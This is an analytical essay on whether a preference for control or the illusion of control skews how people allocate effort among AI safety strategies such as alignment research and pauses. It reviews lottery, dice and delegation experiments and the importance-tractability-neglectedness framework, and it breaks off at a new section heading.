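# Perceived controllability and the choice among AI safety strategies

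## The strategies, and when control should count

Perceived controllability is how far a person believes that their own actions, or their group's, determine whether an option succeeds. It can affect choices: in experiments, people sometimes favour an option they feel they control over one that is more likely to work, and they often avoid options whose odds are unclear. Both tendencies could matter in AI safety, the field that works to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many people in the field fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and lose control of it. They must divide money, careers and political effort among several ways of preventing that, and one person can steer some of these far more than others. (Perceived controllability has no connection with "AI control", the containment of AI systems.)

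### Four strategies and the people who choose

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers look inside models to see how they reach their answers, and run experiments on the models' behaviour. Some hope to hand much of this work to AI systems, since human researchers are scarce and slow.

A pause is a deliberate slowing or halt of frontier AI development, by one developer or by agreement among many. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the two cases separately. A company ahead of its rivals can use its lead for safety work without anyone else's agreement, but only until the rivals catch up. An agreement among companies or countries could last longer, but many parties would have to keep to it.

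Human enhancement means raising human intelligence or judgement, by biological or other means, so that people can handle advanced AI better. Because it would take a long time, its advocates tend to pair it with a pause. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) understands the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to hope mainly that very intelligent people would solve alignment in the time gained by a delay.

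Governance covers the laws, standards, audits and institutions that shape AI development without necessarily slowing it. One version would make it illegal for a company to proceed with a dangerous system until a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards. If no company can meet those standards, governance in effect becomes a pause.

Researchers choose among these strategies when they pick a topic or a job. Donors choose when they make grants. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among the sources of money. The companies decide what to spend on safety and whether to slow down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others made in September 2026. Campaigners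 and officials have a growing role in the choice. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe pro-safety political action committees, which raise money for elections, as major funders in the US midterms. They also report that the Super Intelligence Force, a US government body, has commissioned a review of AI risk.

Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, note that alignment and slowing AI down each already receive substantial money and effort, and that the choice between them is not obvious.

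### Odds, influence and marginal effect

People who call a strategy promising may mean that it will probably succeed, that they have a lot of influence over whether it succeeds, or that their effort would make a good outcome much more likely. A strategy can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

The probability that a strategy succeeds depends on everyone's efforts and a good deal of luck. It also depends on both how feasible the strategy is and how much good it would do if people adopted it, which Westover assesses separately in an essay comparing a pause with alignment. The two can differ greatly. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a slowdown that the US and China would agree to and verify. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), its proposers give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cites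 roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Multiplying the chance of the slowdown by the roughly 85% chance of then avoiding total catastrophe gives about a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and total catastrophe does not.

Influence is how much the result depends on what a person or group does, and for the same strategy it can differ greatly from one person to another. A company can stop its own training runs. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that the company can define such a pause on its own terms, which is much easier than coordinating one with others. A graduate student who wants the same pause has to persuade the company. Perceived controllability is a person's belief about their own influence, and that belief can be wrong.

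A strategy's marginal effect is how much one more unit of effort or money would change the probability of a good outcome. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk as much as possible should compare marginal effects, because only they measure what that person's own effort changes. Extra help makes no difference to a strategy that will succeed or fail regardless.

Suppose a pause has a 20% chance of succeeding, and a year of one person's work would add 0.01 percentage points to that chance. A technical project has a 5% chance, and a year of the same person's work would add 0.05 points. Success would be equally good either way. The person should join the technical project, which is less likely to succeed but more controllable, because a year of work there has a 1 in 2,000 chance of making the difference, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the pause.

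If a year of work on the pause instead added 0.08 points, the odds would still be 20% and 5%, and the technical project might feel just as controllable as before. But joining it would now be a mistake that forgoes 0.03 points, three eighths of what the year could have added. An observer who knew the odds and saw the choice, but did not know the marginal effects, could not tell the sound decision from the bad one.

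A person's marginal effect on a strategy is the change they make to the chance of some intermediate step, multiplied by the change that step makes to the strategy's chance of success. Suppose the researcher's year raises the chance of finishing a new testing tool by 50 points, and the tool would raise the project's chance of success by 0.1 points. The year then adds 0.05 points to the project's chance. If a year of campaigning raises the chance of winning over an important legislature by only 0.8 points, but the legislature's support would raise the pause's chance by 10 points, that year adds 0.08 points. The campaigner's year is therefore worth more, even though the researcher watches the tool take shape week by week and the campaigner will almost certainly have nothing to show for the year.

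In real comparisons, the estimates have to refer to the same final outcome. If the 0.08 points measured only the chance that governments agree to a pause, and such a pause still ended in catastrophe 15% of the time, the figure would fall to 0.068, and it would fall further if things might have gone well without the pause. It may also be enough for either strategy to succeed. In that case, if the two are independent, the technical work helps only in the 80% of cases in which the pause fails, so a year spent on it adds 0.04 points. A year spent on the pause adds 0.0095 points in the first version of the example and 0.076 in the second. Neither adjustment changes the ranking.

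Low odds can still be a warning. A plan with several conditions fails if any one of them fails, and *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticizes Google's April 2025 safety plan on these grounds. Suppose a plan has three independent conditions, and someone can raise the chance of one of them by a percentage point. If the other two each have a 50% chance, the plan's overall chance rises by a quarter of a point. If they each have a 10% chance, it rises by only a hundredth of a point. Unlikely plans therefore often do deserve less effort, but the overall odds are only a rough guide, because the gain also depends on which conditions a person can change. Someone who could raise the chances of the two unlikely conditions might improve the same plan's odds much more.

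### Where control already counts

Nobody can look up figures like 0.05 and 0.08, so people who compare problems usually estimate them in pieces. The best-known method is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, the grantmaking project that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses that version, with the names "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. It is a product of three terms:

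good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle quantities cancel, leaving the good done by one more dollar or one more year of someone's work. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar usually achieves less. When strategies address the same catastrophe, importance hardly varies, so they differ mostly in tractability and neglectedness.

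Control affects a strategy's score through tractability, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines as the share of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Tractability is low for a pause if it depends mostly on governments that campaigners cannot move, because doubling the number of campaigners would then achieve little. It is high for alignment research if adding researchers reliably produces more progress. A careful tractability score therefore already reflects how far success responds to effort. The method gives no extra credit for certainty, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as a certain 10% reduction. 80,000 Hours accepts that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally, but considers the rule a good approximation.

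An analyst who lowers a pause's tractability score because governments are hard to move, and then marks the pause down again because the outcome is "out of our hands", has counted one fact twice. 80,000 Hours warns that informal use of the framework can lead to double counting. In its scoring system, every two points stand for a factor of ten. Suppose a pause scores three points higher than a technical project on neglectedness and two points lower on tractability. The pause comes out one point ahead, which makes it about three times as good a use of an extra dollar. Subtracting another two points for lack of control puts it one point behind. 80,000 Hours would consider either result a close call, as it does any gap of three points or less, but the reversal comes entirely from the double counting.

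Tractability describes what a typical extra worker achieves, so it is legitimate to adjust for the individual. A former diplomat, for example, may have much more influence over a treaty than the average recruit. 80,000 Hours makes this adjustment with a bonus for personal fit of up to four points, which represents a factor of a hundred. Personal fit should also include motivation, since a person who finds an area totally demotivating will get almost nothing done in it. If a sense of control keeps a researcher working hard, that benefit should go into the estimate of what the researcher's year would achieve, and the feeling should not be counted again separately.

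The framework is used to estimate the marginal effect, and *Evaluation Frameworks* states plainly that it is only a proxy. 80,000 Hours calls tractability typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast, and gives political advocacy and original research as examples of work whose cost-effectiveness is extremely hard to calculate directly. Campaigning for a pause is political advocacy, and technical alignment is original research. When an estimate is this hard to make, people could easily rely on a feeling of control instead. That is plausible, but it does not show that people do so in AI safety.

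### How the choice goes wrong

A bias here is a systematic tendency to choose an option with a smaller marginal effect than an available alternative, judged on the evidence the person had at the time. "Systematic" means the errors lean the same way across many choices. One decision that turned out badly is not enough to show a bias. A preference for controllable options is not enough either, since those options sometimes have the larger marginal effect.

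This tendency can arise in three ways. The second version of the example, in which the pause adds 0.08 points and the technical project adds 0.05, helps to tell them apart. People may overestimate their influence, like a researcher who believes that a year on the technical project would add 0.10 points. They may value control for its own sake, like a researcher who knows both figures but still chooses the technical project to make the decisions and do the work personally. Or they may avoid unclear odds, like a researcher who thinks the pause figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.16, with an average of 0.08, and prefers a dependable 0.05.

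All of these people choose the technical project, but for different reasons. Better information might change the mind of a researcher whose estimates are too high, but not of one whose estimates are already right. In private life, preferring control may not be a mistake. It becomes one when the person aims to reduce the risk as much as possible, because other people then bear the extra risk. Psychologists have found each tendency in laboratory experiments, but no published experiment appears to have tested for them in people choosing among AI safety strategies.

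The opposite mistake is to dismiss an option where one has real leverage because it looks unlikely to succeed. In the first version of the example, a person who turned down the technical project because of its 5% chance would make this mistake. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, described something similar. In Grace's experience, people who feared extinction from AI had long dismissed slowing it down as too hard, yet took on equally daunting technical problems with enthusiasm. Grace objected most strongly to this double standard of ambition, but granted that the impression came from one corner of a large community. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives a consistent history: the field considered a global pause a slim hope until about 2023, then raised its estimate of the odds as the public took notice of ChatGPT.

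Carlsmith likewise thinks that people are often too quick to dismiss restraint as unlikely, because they judge it by today's politics and forget how much those may change as AI transforms daily life. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each race to superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing is therefore the better choice if the rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and even a country that badly wants to win may prefer to wait. Because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, a widespread belief that a pause is hopeless can help to make it so. The argument assumes that both sides take the danger seriously, and Carlsmith concedes that a government which does not might race whatever the other did.

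The standard can also count against a pause, because the leverage has to be real. Alexander supports work towards a global pause, but objects to giving up the chance of good alignment work inside leading companies for "infinitesimal" gains in the odds of one. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under strong international cooperation and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort, but still recommends that most work go to plans that need only a single company, or a small team within one. The case for human enhancement depends even more on a claim of leverage. If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?* calls enhancement "highly leveraged" while admitting that it may well not work out. Those two judgements are compatible, but the evidence given is conversations with biotech researchers who see promising approaches.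 This bears on whether enhancement is possible, but doesn't show how much an extra dollar would change the chance of getting it in time.

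## Overestimating one's influence

Researchers overestimate their influence if they think a year of technical work will add 0.10 points to the chance of a good outcome when it will add only 0.05. Psychologists have studied this error mostly with lotteries, dice and roulette wheels, because any belief that one can influence a fair game of chance must be false. They call such a belief an illusion of control. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the best-known result from the original experiments.

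### Langer's lotteries

Langer (1975) named the effect in *The Illusion of Control* and defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds justify. Langer proposed that it arises when a game of chance resembles a game of skill. Choosing carefully and getting involved help in games of skill, so people may act as if they also help in a lottery. Langer's experiments also tested two other cues, familiarity and competition.

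In the best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets in the form of cards with pictures of football players. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) reports that 27 people chose their own card, and the experimenter handed matching cards to another 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and let the owners name a price. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, while those who had been given one asked for $1.96.

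Asking too much for a ticket is fairly harmless, but turning down better odds is a more serious mistake. *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control* (Chodzyńska and Polak, 2020) describes the experiment in which Langer's participants did this. Each person held one of 26 tickets, only one of which would win. Some had chosen their ticket and some had not, and the tickets carried either familiar letters or strange symbols. Two days before the draw, an experimenter phoned and offered to exchange the ticket for one with a 1 in 21 chance, which would have raised the chance of winning from 3.8% to 4.8%. People who had chosen their ticket were less likely to accept, and so were people whose ticket carried a familiar letter.

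Langer got a similar result when participants did not choose their numbers. Some learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over successive days, while others learned them all at once. The experimenter then offered everyone a ticket in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Clark and Wohl report that 64% of the people who had learned their numbers gradually kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the others. An AI safety researcher who behaved the same way would stay with a strategy after hearing of a better one, simply because they had been involved in it for longer.

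But people can refuse a swap without overrating their odds. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets, then offered to swap each ticket for a different one plus a little money. Fewer than half agreed, although over 90% agreed to the same offer when it involved pens. Further experiments ruled out that the students thought their own ticket was more likely to win. They were reluctant because they might regret the swap if their old ticket won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that people tend to expect more regret over active decisions, which could explain why Langer's choosers kept their tickets. Some may also just have liked the football player on the card.

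### Paying for control that does nothing

In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016) argue that a convincing illusion of control should lead people to put themselves at a disadvantage. They could name only a few studies that had tested this. In 1992, Friedland, Keinan and Regev let people stop a roulette wheel with a handbrake and gave them electric shocks when they lost. The players kept using the brake even when it reduced their chance of winning and so made a shock more likely. In 1998, Dixon, Hayes and Ebbs found that roulette players would pay to place their own bets instead of having them placed at random, but only five people took part.

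Cost strongly affects whether people choose to roll a die themselves. Grou and Tabak reported in 2008 that 67% of their participants did so when it was free, while only 12% paid extra to do so. Charness and Gneezy found much the same in 2010. In their study, 68% preferred to roll the die themselves when it was free, and 9% were willing to give up 5% of their money to do so.

Tobias-Webb and colleagues ran their own test with 78 Cambridge students. In each round, a computer dealt 13 cards, including one ace, face down around a wheel. A student won £1 if the ace lay under the wheel's white segment and lost £1 if it lay under the red one. The students could turn the segments for free in some rounds, for 10 pence in others, and not at all in the rest. The program had fixed the number of wins and losses in advance, so students who paid to turn the segments got nothing for their money.

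The students paid in 19% of the rounds where they had to pay to turn the segments. Just over a third of them never paid, and the same number paid in at least five of the 18 rounds. When they did turn the segments, their confidence of winning was about 3.5 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than when they couldn't. This difference is small, and most students said afterwards that winning had taken little skill. Students who saw more skill in the game did pay more often, so some of the payments probably reflected an illusion of control. Students may have made other payments just to have some fun during a dull hour.

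Wanting control does not require any false belief about it. In an experiment that Li published in 2011, fewer than 5% of participants thought that control would improve their chance of winning, even among those who opted to have it. (People also pay for control that is real, which is a different matter.)

### Does choosing cause the illusion?

Doubts about Langer's results are long-standing. Clark and Wohl recall that in early research on gambling, Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to replicate them with coin tosses and dice. In 1995 Kühberger and colleagues reported four replication attempts, which the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites as a sign that the effect is less robust than Langer implied. Other attempts succeeded, including *Deployment of Personal Luck*, in which choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win.

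Klusowski and colleagues tested the claim on a much larger scale, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data, and expected to confirm the effect. In the first seven experiments, participants either picked their own numbers or colours in a lottery or received random ones. Choosing made no difference. In the first experiment, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In an experiment with real bets, both groups staked an average of 21 cents out of 50. The result was the same in two experiments that left the odds unclear, as they always are for people comparing AI safety strategies.

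A null result can mean that the measure was too crude to detect an effect. To check, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which choosing actually helped, because the numbers' chances of winning ranged from 10% to 60%. People who chose their number bet 25 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for the others. When every number had the same 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

A small effect did appear when participants estimated the probability that a box contained a prize. With three boxes, participants who chose their box gave it a 35.6% chance and the others gave theirs 32.1%, when the right answer was a third. The difference came from a minority, since at least three quarters of the participants in each experiment of this kind gave exactly the right probability.

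Klusowski and colleagues attribute it to beliefs that this minority already held. Suppose that 20% of people wrongly think the middle of three boxes has a 50% chance of holding the prize and the other two have 25% each. Everyone else thinks each box has a one-in-three chance. If people choose their boxes, the 20% all take the middle one, and people's average estimate of their own chance of winning is 36.7%. If a computer assigns the boxes, only a third of the 20% get the middle one, and the average is 33.3%. Choosers therefore appear more confident by 3.4 points, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs about the boxes.

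The last two experiments tested this account directly. Some participants estimated the chances before they had a box, and others did so after choosing one or receiving one at random. People did not give their favourite box a higher chance after picking it, as they should have if choosing creates an illusion. The average for the favourite box was 40% before choosing and 38% after in one experiment, and 38% before and 37% after in the other.

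In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Of those who chose a box, 22.0% gave uneven estimates, compared with 22.2% of those who were given one. The data were 50 times more probable if choosing had no effect than if it had one. Superstition predicted uneven estimates much better than choosing did. People who believed in things like fate and horoscopes were more likely to think that one box was luckier than another.

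Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but suspect Klusowski and colleagues of attacking a straw man. Lottery players pick family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and Clark and Wohl treat choice as just one of many things that can strengthen such beliefs. Their defence still allows that people hold these false beliefs, but no longer claims that choosing is enough to produce them. Klusowski and colleagues did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement, and they allow that any of these might cause a real illusion of control. There is some evidence against familiarity, since Chodzyńska and Polak found that people were no more hopeful about cards with letters than about cards with runes.

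People can be too hopeful about a lottery. Chodzyńska and Polak asked 120 students to pick one of 25 cards and say how much they believed they would win. The average answer was 40%, ten times the true chance of 4%. It fell to 22% among students who had seen the true chance on the screen. All the students had chosen their card, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing made them more hopeful. Arithmetic may explain part of the overestimate, because even the students who had seen the true chance put it at 9.5% on average when asked for the objective chance later.

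In AI safety, a person's choice of field may reveal a belief about their influence rather than cause it. People who think that technical alignment responds well to effort are more likely to go into it. A survey might therefore find that alignment researchers rate their own influence more highly than campaigners rate it, even if choosing the field had not affected anyone's judgement. This result would not show that the researchers were wrong, since some of them may have chosen the field because they really do have more influence there.

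Choosing can also select for errors people have already made. Klusowski and colleagues cite Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), who found that people seem overoptimistic about their choices because they tend to choose the options they have overestimated. Suppose that a year of work would add 0.05 points to either of two strategies, and that a person's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.07, independently of the other. The estimates are right on average, but the person picks the strategy with the higher estimate. At least one of the two will be 0.07 three quarters of the time, so the average estimate for the chosen strategy is 0.06, a fifth too high.

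### When money is at stake

Economists have generally found less illusion of control than psychologists have. Filippin and Crosetto (2015), in *Click’n’Roll*, wondered whether this was because economists had only let people roll the dice, and not shape the gamble. They paid 331 people to play a game with 100 boxes, one of which held a bomb. Players earned 10 cents for every box they collected, but lost everything if they had taken the bomb. Someone who collects *k* boxes has a (100 − *k*)% chance of keeping the money, so collecting 50 gives the highest average earnings.

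In the basic version, the computer collected boxes until the player stopped it, and an experimenter then rolled two dice to place the bomb. In other versions, players rolled the dice themselves, some after extra practice, or clicked to collect each box. Players who felt more in control should have collected more boxes. The averages were 49 boxes in the basic version, 50 for players who rolled, 49 for those who had practised and 47 for those who clicked, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Players' beliefs about their odds were accurate on average in every group.

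Filippin and Crosetto conclude that money probably eliminates the illusion, but they did not run an unpaid version of the game, so their experiment cannot show that money was the reason. The illusion was also absent in one of the experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, where participants only imagined choosing a chocolate. Filippin and Crosetto also made sure everyone understood the game before playing, with questions that included whether the bomb's location depended on how many boxes they took. People choosing an AI safety strategy get no such briefing, and nobody pays them for the accuracy of their estimates.

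### Misjudging influence that is real

Unlike in a lottery, effort can make a difference in AI safety, so the likely mistake is overestimating one's influence rather than imagining it entirely. Clark and Wohl make the same point about poker players and stock traders, who have some skill but tend to overestimate it. According to *Illusion of Control Bias In Psychology*, one study found that the more traders felt in control, the worse they performed. This correlation might also arise if trading badly made people cling to a sense of control.

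A simple task with a light bulb shows how such misjudgements can arise. On each trial, a person decides whether to press a button, and the bulb then either lights up or stays dark. The person's influence is the chance that it lights up after a press minus the chance that it lights up without one. Tobias-Webb and colleagues gave their students a version in which this difference was always zero, but the students still reported some control. They took frequent success as a sign of influence. When the bulb lit up on 25% of trials, they rated their control at 9 out of 100 if they stood to lose money and 15 if they stood to win it. When it lit up on 75% of trials, the ratings rose to 35 and 43.

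Students who pressed more often also gave slightly higher ratings. Someone who presses every time never sees what the bulb would have done without a press. Asking people to think analytically can reduce this kind of error, at least in the laboratory. In the experiment in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, people reported the most control when their successes became more frequent over time. As a general explanation, the review *Illusions of Control* proposes that people judge their control by whether they intended the outcome and whether their action seems connected to it.

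Technical researchers often work under these conditions. They intend their results, see them follow from their own work, and may have successes every week, while a campaigner for an international agreement has far fewer. If the laboratory findings carry over, researchers should be more prone to overestimate their influence, but probably not at every step. A researcher building a testing tool does control whether it gets finished. The danger is that the researcher also feels in control of the next step, the tool's effect on whether AI turns out well, where there is almost no feedback.

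Experiments in which people have no control can also make them look more biased than they are. If the true answer is zero and the scale starts at zero, every mistake is an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) avoided this problem by also giving people tasks in which they had a lot of control. Tobias-Webb and colleagues report that people overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. People may therefore just be bad at judging how much control they have, rather than generally inclined to exaggerate it.

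This is what one would expect of people who combine weak evidence with a prior guess:

judged control = *w* × true control + (1 − *w*) × prior guess

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to the evidence, between 0 and 1, and we assume for simplicity that the evidence is right on average. If the prior guess is 50% and *w* is 0.6, someone with no control will report 20%, and someone with complete control will report 80%. Better evidence raises *w* and shrinks both errors.

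This implies that people with real political influence may underrate it. The head of a leading AI company has nearly complete control over whether the company stops a training run. If that person behaves like the participants in these experiments, they will underestimate their ability to stop it, and a pause by one company will seem harder than it is. A minister who can block a bill by withholding a signature might make the same mistake.

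Whether people who work on a pause would be expected to underestimate or overestimate their influence depends on the particular decision and their part in it. A campaigner whose year of work raises the chance of winning over a legislature by 0.8 percentage points has very little control over the result by the standards of these experiments, and would be expected to overestimate it. Even a head of government has only partial control over an international agreement. The prediction therefore gives no reason to raise every estimate for a pause or lower every estimate for alignment.

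Feeling powerful may also make people overestimate their control. *Illusion of Control Bias In Psychology* reports an experiment by Fast and colleagues (2009) in which people who felt more powerful had a stronger illusion of control. This finding and that of Gino, Sharek and Moore can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Fast and colleagues had people choose whether to roll a die themselves, and feeling powerful gives no one control over a die. An official could underestimate their influence over a domestic law and still overestimate their ability to sway a foreign government.

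### Control and the return on extra effort

Someone can judge correctly that an outcome is controllable and still be wrong about whether more effort would give them more control. A treasure-hunt game separates the two questions. In two preregistered studies, 514 people played it online, travelling around a series of imaginary planets. On each trip they tried to reach a treasure worth 150 coins by catching a train or a plane. One ticket cost 40 coins, two cost 60 and three cost 80, and each extra ticket gave the player another chance to board. Players could also walk for free. Walking, or missing the ride, led to the treasure only 20% of the time.

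If *p* is the chance of boarding, a trip earns an average of 30 + 120*p* coins, minus the cost of the tickets. Walking earns 30. One ticket costs 40 coins, so it is worth buying if it gives more than a one in three chance of boarding. The two extra tickets together cost another 40, so they are worth buying only if they add more than 1/3 to *p*. The planets in this table are invented, but the prices are the game's.

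| Planet | Chance of boarding with one ticket | Chance of boarding with three tickets | Average earnings with one ticket | Average earnings with three tickets | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is cheap | 80% | 85% | 86 | 52 | One ticket |
| Control takes extra effort | 20% | 85% | 14 | 52 | Three tickets |
| Little control at any price | 10% | 15% | 2 | −32 | Walk |

The first two planets are equally controllable with three tickets, but the extra tickets are wasted on one and essential on the other.

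The players had to work out from experience what kind of planet they were on, and most did so fairly well. They bought tickets more often where they could control the outcome, and bought more extra tickets only where these helped. After failing with three tickets, they mostly gave up and walked, as if they had inferred that fewer tickets would not work either.

The researchers fitted a model to each player's choices and found consistent differences between players. Some seemed to assume from the start that planets were controllable and wasted tickets where nothing worked. Others seemed to assume that extra effort would help and bought three tickets where one would have been enough. The two assumptions were almost unrelated, sharing no more than 5% of their variance. A person can therefore be realistic about whether they can influence a problem and still be badly wrong about how much an additional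 unit of effort would achieve.

Tractability, which measures how much more progress extra effort would bring, corresponds to the value of the extra tickets. The people in charge of a company have a great deal of control over whether it stops its own training, but a donor who doubled the budget of the office that makes the decision would achieve almost nothing. Any one campaigner may be unable to control AI policy, but a campaign with twice as many people might do far better. A feeling of control is a poor guide to tractability in both cases, because it mostly reflects what a person can already do.

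Players in the treasure hunt made 30 trips to each planet and saw after every trip where they had ended up. Nobody gets 30 attempts at an international agreement or at aligning a superintelligence, so people's starting assumptions probably matter more in AI safety than they did in the game. The game also left out diminishing returns, since the third ticket helped as much as the second.

Large experiments have not supported the claim that choosing something makes people overrate its chances. There is better evidence that people misjudge their influence, particularly when they succeed often and rarely see what would have happened without them. If a researcher believes that a year's work will add 0.10 points, it is better to ask how they arrived at the figure and whether they have any evidence of what would happen if they did something else. The fact that they chose the work is not enough reason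 to doubt their estimate.

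## Giving up better odds to keep control

People can judge their influence correctly and still prefer the option they control. One researcher in the earlier example knowingly gives up 0.03 points by choosing the technical project over the pause. That loss is a control premium, the expected gain a person gives up to make a decision or do a task themselves.

Choices alone can't distinguish a control premium from overconfidence, because people who expect to do better than others also refuse to let others decide for them. In Charness and Gneezy's experiment, the few people who gave up money to roll their own die may have wanted control, or they may have thought they were luckier rollers. To distinguish between these explanations, experimenters need to know what people believe about the odds before they choose.

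### Betting on oneself or on a partner

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) asked for those beliefs first. The headline percentages below come from this working paper and differ from those in the article they published in 2014.

Students at the University of Delaware worked in anonymous pairs, and each partner had a different quiz of ten puzzles. The students first looked at all 20 puzzles for 15 seconds each. They estimated their own chance of solving each puzzle in their quiz and their partner's chance of solving each puzzle in the other, and they were paid for accuracy. They then made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if they solved a particular puzzle from their own quiz and a bet that paid $20 if their partner solved a particular puzzle from the other quiz. While choosing, they saw their two estimates but not the puzzles, so they had no new reason to revise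 the odds. They took the quiz after making all ten choices.

The computer picked the puzzles at random, so students who had accurate beliefs and wanted to earn as much as possible would have bet on themselves half the time. Because the students tended to rate themselves above their partners, their own estimates would have justified doing so 56.3% of the time. They bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. Overconfidence explains 6.3 of the 9.9 percentage points above half, which leaves 3.6 for a preference for control.

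That effect is small, but in most of the choices one bet was clearly better than the other. When the two estimates were within 10 points of each other, students bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, though their estimates justified doing so only 53.8% of the time. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, students almost always took the better bet.

Owens and colleagues also worked out the premium each student would pay for control. A student with a premium of 6 percentage points bets on themselves unless the partner's chance is more than 6 points higher. The choices of 82% of the students fitted a rule of this kind, but they give only a range for each premium. A student who bets on the partner when 20 points behind, and on themselves when the chances are equal, could have a premium anywhere from 0 to 20 points. Taking the midpoint of each range gives an average premium of 6.0 points,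 worth $1.19. Counting everyone who never knowingly gave up money as having no premium gives an average of 3.1 points, worth $0.62. The bets earned about $8 on average, so the premium was 8% to 15% of expected earnings. By the second method, 18 of 69 students paid for control, six paid to avoid it and 45 did neither.

Another 22 students chose between the bets without estimating any chances, and they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the odds on the screen had made the other students bet on themselves less often. Later papers often quote a comparison of 65% with 56%, in which the first figure seems to come from this group's choices and the second from the other students' beliefs.

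Students knew more about themselves than about their partners, so some may have bet on themselves to avoid ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the odds. To test this, Owens and colleagues gave some groups more information about their partners. All figures in this table are percentage points.

| What students knew about the partner's chances | Bets on oneself beyond what the estimates justified | Average premium, stricter count | Average premium, midpoints |
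|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| The puzzle and the partner's own estimate | 5.8 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| All of this, the partner's score on an earlier quiz, and how often past students had solved the puzzle | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

In the group with the most information, the excess of bets on oneself almost disappeared, but the average student's premium was higher than in the other groups. Owens and colleagues attribute this to a few students who repeatedly gave up money to bet on their partners. Those students have a large effect when all the choices are pooled, but each counts only once in the average, which leaves out the most extreme of them because that student's choices followed no consistent rule. Owens and colleagues conclude that the premium does not depend on ambiguity. With only about 20 students in each of the last two rows, it is safer to say that they found no good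 evidence that it does.

### Turning down a better adviser

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, made the cost of keeping control easier to see. They analysed the choices of 50 people who tried to pick the winner from pairs of coloured shapes. In some rounds a correct choice won £10, and in others it avoided a loss of £10. The outcomes were random, so participants were right half the time whatever they did. After 120 rounds, they could hand each decision to a computer algorithm, whose success rate and fee were shown on screen. The algorithm was the better deal in half of these rounds. In others it was worth less than guessing, for example when it was right 90% of the time but charged £5.

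When the algorithm was the better deal, participants still chose for themselves 47% of the time in rounds with gains and 48% of the time in rounds with losses. When they would have done better on their own, they handed the choice to the algorithm only 5% of the time. These mistakes cost them about 70 pence a round. Participants did not hand over more of the decisions that could lose them money, though they might have been expected to do so to avoid blaming themselves afterwards.

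Overconfidence was again part of the reason, since participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time. But even if that had been true, they would have wrongly kept control in 44% of the relevant rounds with gains and wrongly handed it over in only 9%. For gains, the average participant was as likely to hand over control as to keep it only when the algorithm was worth £2.50 more than they thought their own choice was. This premium of about 44% is far above the 8% to 15% in the quiz experiment.

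Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues believe that participants knew what they were giving up to keep control. They asked people how often they had made the right decision about whether to hand over control, and the average answer was close to the truth. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people can know that they were right about three quarters of the time without knowing that nearly all their mistakes were refusals to hand over control. Participants also saw each pair of shapes before they decided, so they may have felt surer about some pairs than others, which a single estimate of their overall success rate cannot rule out. Owens and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the puzzles.

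A donor who wants to reduce AI risk faces a similar choice between picking grants personally and giving to a fund whose staff know the area better. But funds do not display a success rate next to their fee, so a donor can much more easily believe that their own judgement is as good.

### When an estimate is also a bid for control

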